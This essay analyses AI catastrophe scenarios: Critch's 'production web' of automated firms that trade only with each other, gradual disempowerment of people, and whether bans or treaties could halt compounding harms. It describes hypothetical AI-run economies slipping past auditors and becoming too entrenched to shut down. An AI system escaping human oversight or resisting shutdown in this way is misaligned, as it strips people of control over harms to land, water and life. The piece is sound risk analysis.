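The EU's AI Act shows roughly how much time AI could save in regulating a harm. If AI had made companies' preparation for the Act instantaneous and changed nothing else, the whole process would have taken about 3.3 years instead of 6.6. For a harm that doubles every year and gives about 6.6 years of warning, the shorter process would use up half of the warning time instead of all of it.

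Agreement is harder to automate. Somebody has to accept a loss, and voters, judges and foreign governments have to be persuaded that the loss is necessary. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on how people might lose power to AI, is hopeful even here, because leaders with truthful, superintelligent assistants would know that their current course led to catastrophe, and AI could help them negotiate a way out. This depends on people having solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what they intend, and on leaders taking the advice. British ministers had good scientific advice in the autumn of 2020 and still locked down late.

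AI would speed up the companies as well. In Critch and Russell's story, firms automate their management because automated firms trade fastest with each other, and government auditors learn little because there are no records a person could follow. Something like this happened on a small scale in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People could only intervene afterwards. They managed to reverse the damage, but they could not do the same for dead farmland or an extinct species.

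### Why might nobody stop it?

A natural reply is that somebody would switch the machines off. Critch (2021) tries to explain how this could fail in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process continues regardless of which people, companies or machines perform each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one member wanders off, and that person usually catches up.

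Critch applies this to what he calls a production web. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages them because firms without it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until they need nothing from people. They keep selling cheap goods, so their harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

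These three examples are not equally plausible. Burning all the coal, oil and gas that Nachtrieb and Smith count would use up only about 4 percent of the atmosphere's oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would be a much more urgent problem. Land is a more serious worry. If solar panels turn a fifth of an average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre into electricity, supplying 31 times today's energy use would take about 14 million square kilometres of panels, as much as all the world's arable land. Growth would reach that point after five doublings. The panels could go in deserts first, but a machine economy that didn't need food would not itself benefit from sparing farmland.

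Critch tells the story in three versions. Different jobs disappear first in each, but competition always leads to the same end. In one version, governments demand better reporting, but some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. By the time people ask for a shutdown, it would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In Critch and Russell's later version, a shutdown can succeed, but it brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

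Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about gradual disempowerment. In Jedlička's summary, AI replaces people as workers, makers of culture and officials, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests because they no longer need human help. The people who would object to a physical harm might therefore lose their influence before the harm became serious. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that preventing the use of AI would be far harder than pausing its development, because every firm and country that could gain from using it would have to hold back.

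Binder similarly concludes that bans would fail because some country would accept the robots. If one American state forbids them, the factories go to a neighboring state. If the United States forbids them, China gains the larger industrial base. If both countries agree to a ban, they must still stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would persist because any country that did so would be vastly richer within a few years.

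All of this is argument, and much of it is openly fiction. The observed evidence is more modest. Critch and Russell cite the oil and tobacco industries, which interfered with regulation for years even though people founded and ran them. This shows that a profitable industry can delay a response, but both industries needed customers and workers, and governments did eventually restrict smoking.

The production web is also hard to reconcile with yearly doublings. Critch and Russell write that the world changes so gradually that collective action is difficult to start. A harm that doubles every year is gradual only at the beginning. It goes from a quarter of the lethal level to all of it in two years, which is sudden for environmental damage. Gradual change could explain why nobody acts when the harm is at 1 percent of the lethal level, but by 25 percent the main obstacle would be a lack of time.

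*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical that competition alone could ruin everyone, mainly because people would still own the machines. It expects a handful of governments and AI companies to be in charge, with leaders who would have strong reasons to prevent their own downfall. It asks for concrete cases in which a strong incentive would lead to huge emissions or an end to food production, and finds the pressures unconvincing in the examples it considers.

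Competition between the leading rivals can be treated as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped. When the same sides meet repeatedly, they can punish cheating, so stopping can become the sensible choice. But compounding makes this harder, because a rival that secretly resumes growth could gain a large lead before anyone punishes it. Inspectors would have to find cheating within a fraction of a doubling time, which may be possible for power plants and steel mills that satellites can see.

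The notes are, by their own account, rough and based on a couple of days' reading. They also include a stronger version of the argument they criticise, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and a public that has stopped caring what happens in 20 years' time. More troubling, they suggest that leaders could, at worst, sit in a bunker while fierce competition went on above them. That answers the claim that everybody would lose power, but a physical harm could still kill most of humanity while the few people able to stop it stayed safe.

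### Limits that rivals have accepted

Competitors do sometimes agree to hold back. Under the Montreal Protocol, competing chemical companies and countries gave up CFCs. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range land-based missiles. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Critch and Russell give the example of food and drug regulation in the United States, which requires rival companies to test their products and keep records that officials can read.

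These cases weaken Binder's argument when a limit can target the harm without restricting the rest of the economy. The Montreal Protocol banned certain chemicals, not refrigerators, so no country had to become poorer than its neighbours to comply. A treaty on an industrial poison could work the same way. But a limit on waste heat would be close to a limit on the size of the economy, so countries would have to give up much of what they were competing for.

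The missile treaty is encouraging because enemies agreed to give up military power. But missiles earn no profits and don't build more missiles. The treaty also took six years from the start of talks to the signing, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

Binder may also overstate how easily an automated economy could start up anywhere. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, which have so far depended on one Dutch company, ASML, for their most important machines. While that remains true, a few governments could deny the technology to most others. Their advantage would shrink once a machine economy could build its own chip factories.

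A partial ban can help, but the gaps matter a great deal. Suppose a harm stands at 1 percent of the lethal level and doubles every year, and countries with 90 percent of the machines freeze their industry. If the remaining tenth keeps doubling, the harm becomes lethal 3.3 years later than without the ban. If the freeze covers 99 percent, the delay is 6.6 years. The countries that agreed would have to use those years to persuade the others to join, which should be easier if the holdout is a small importer of chips than if it is China or the United States.
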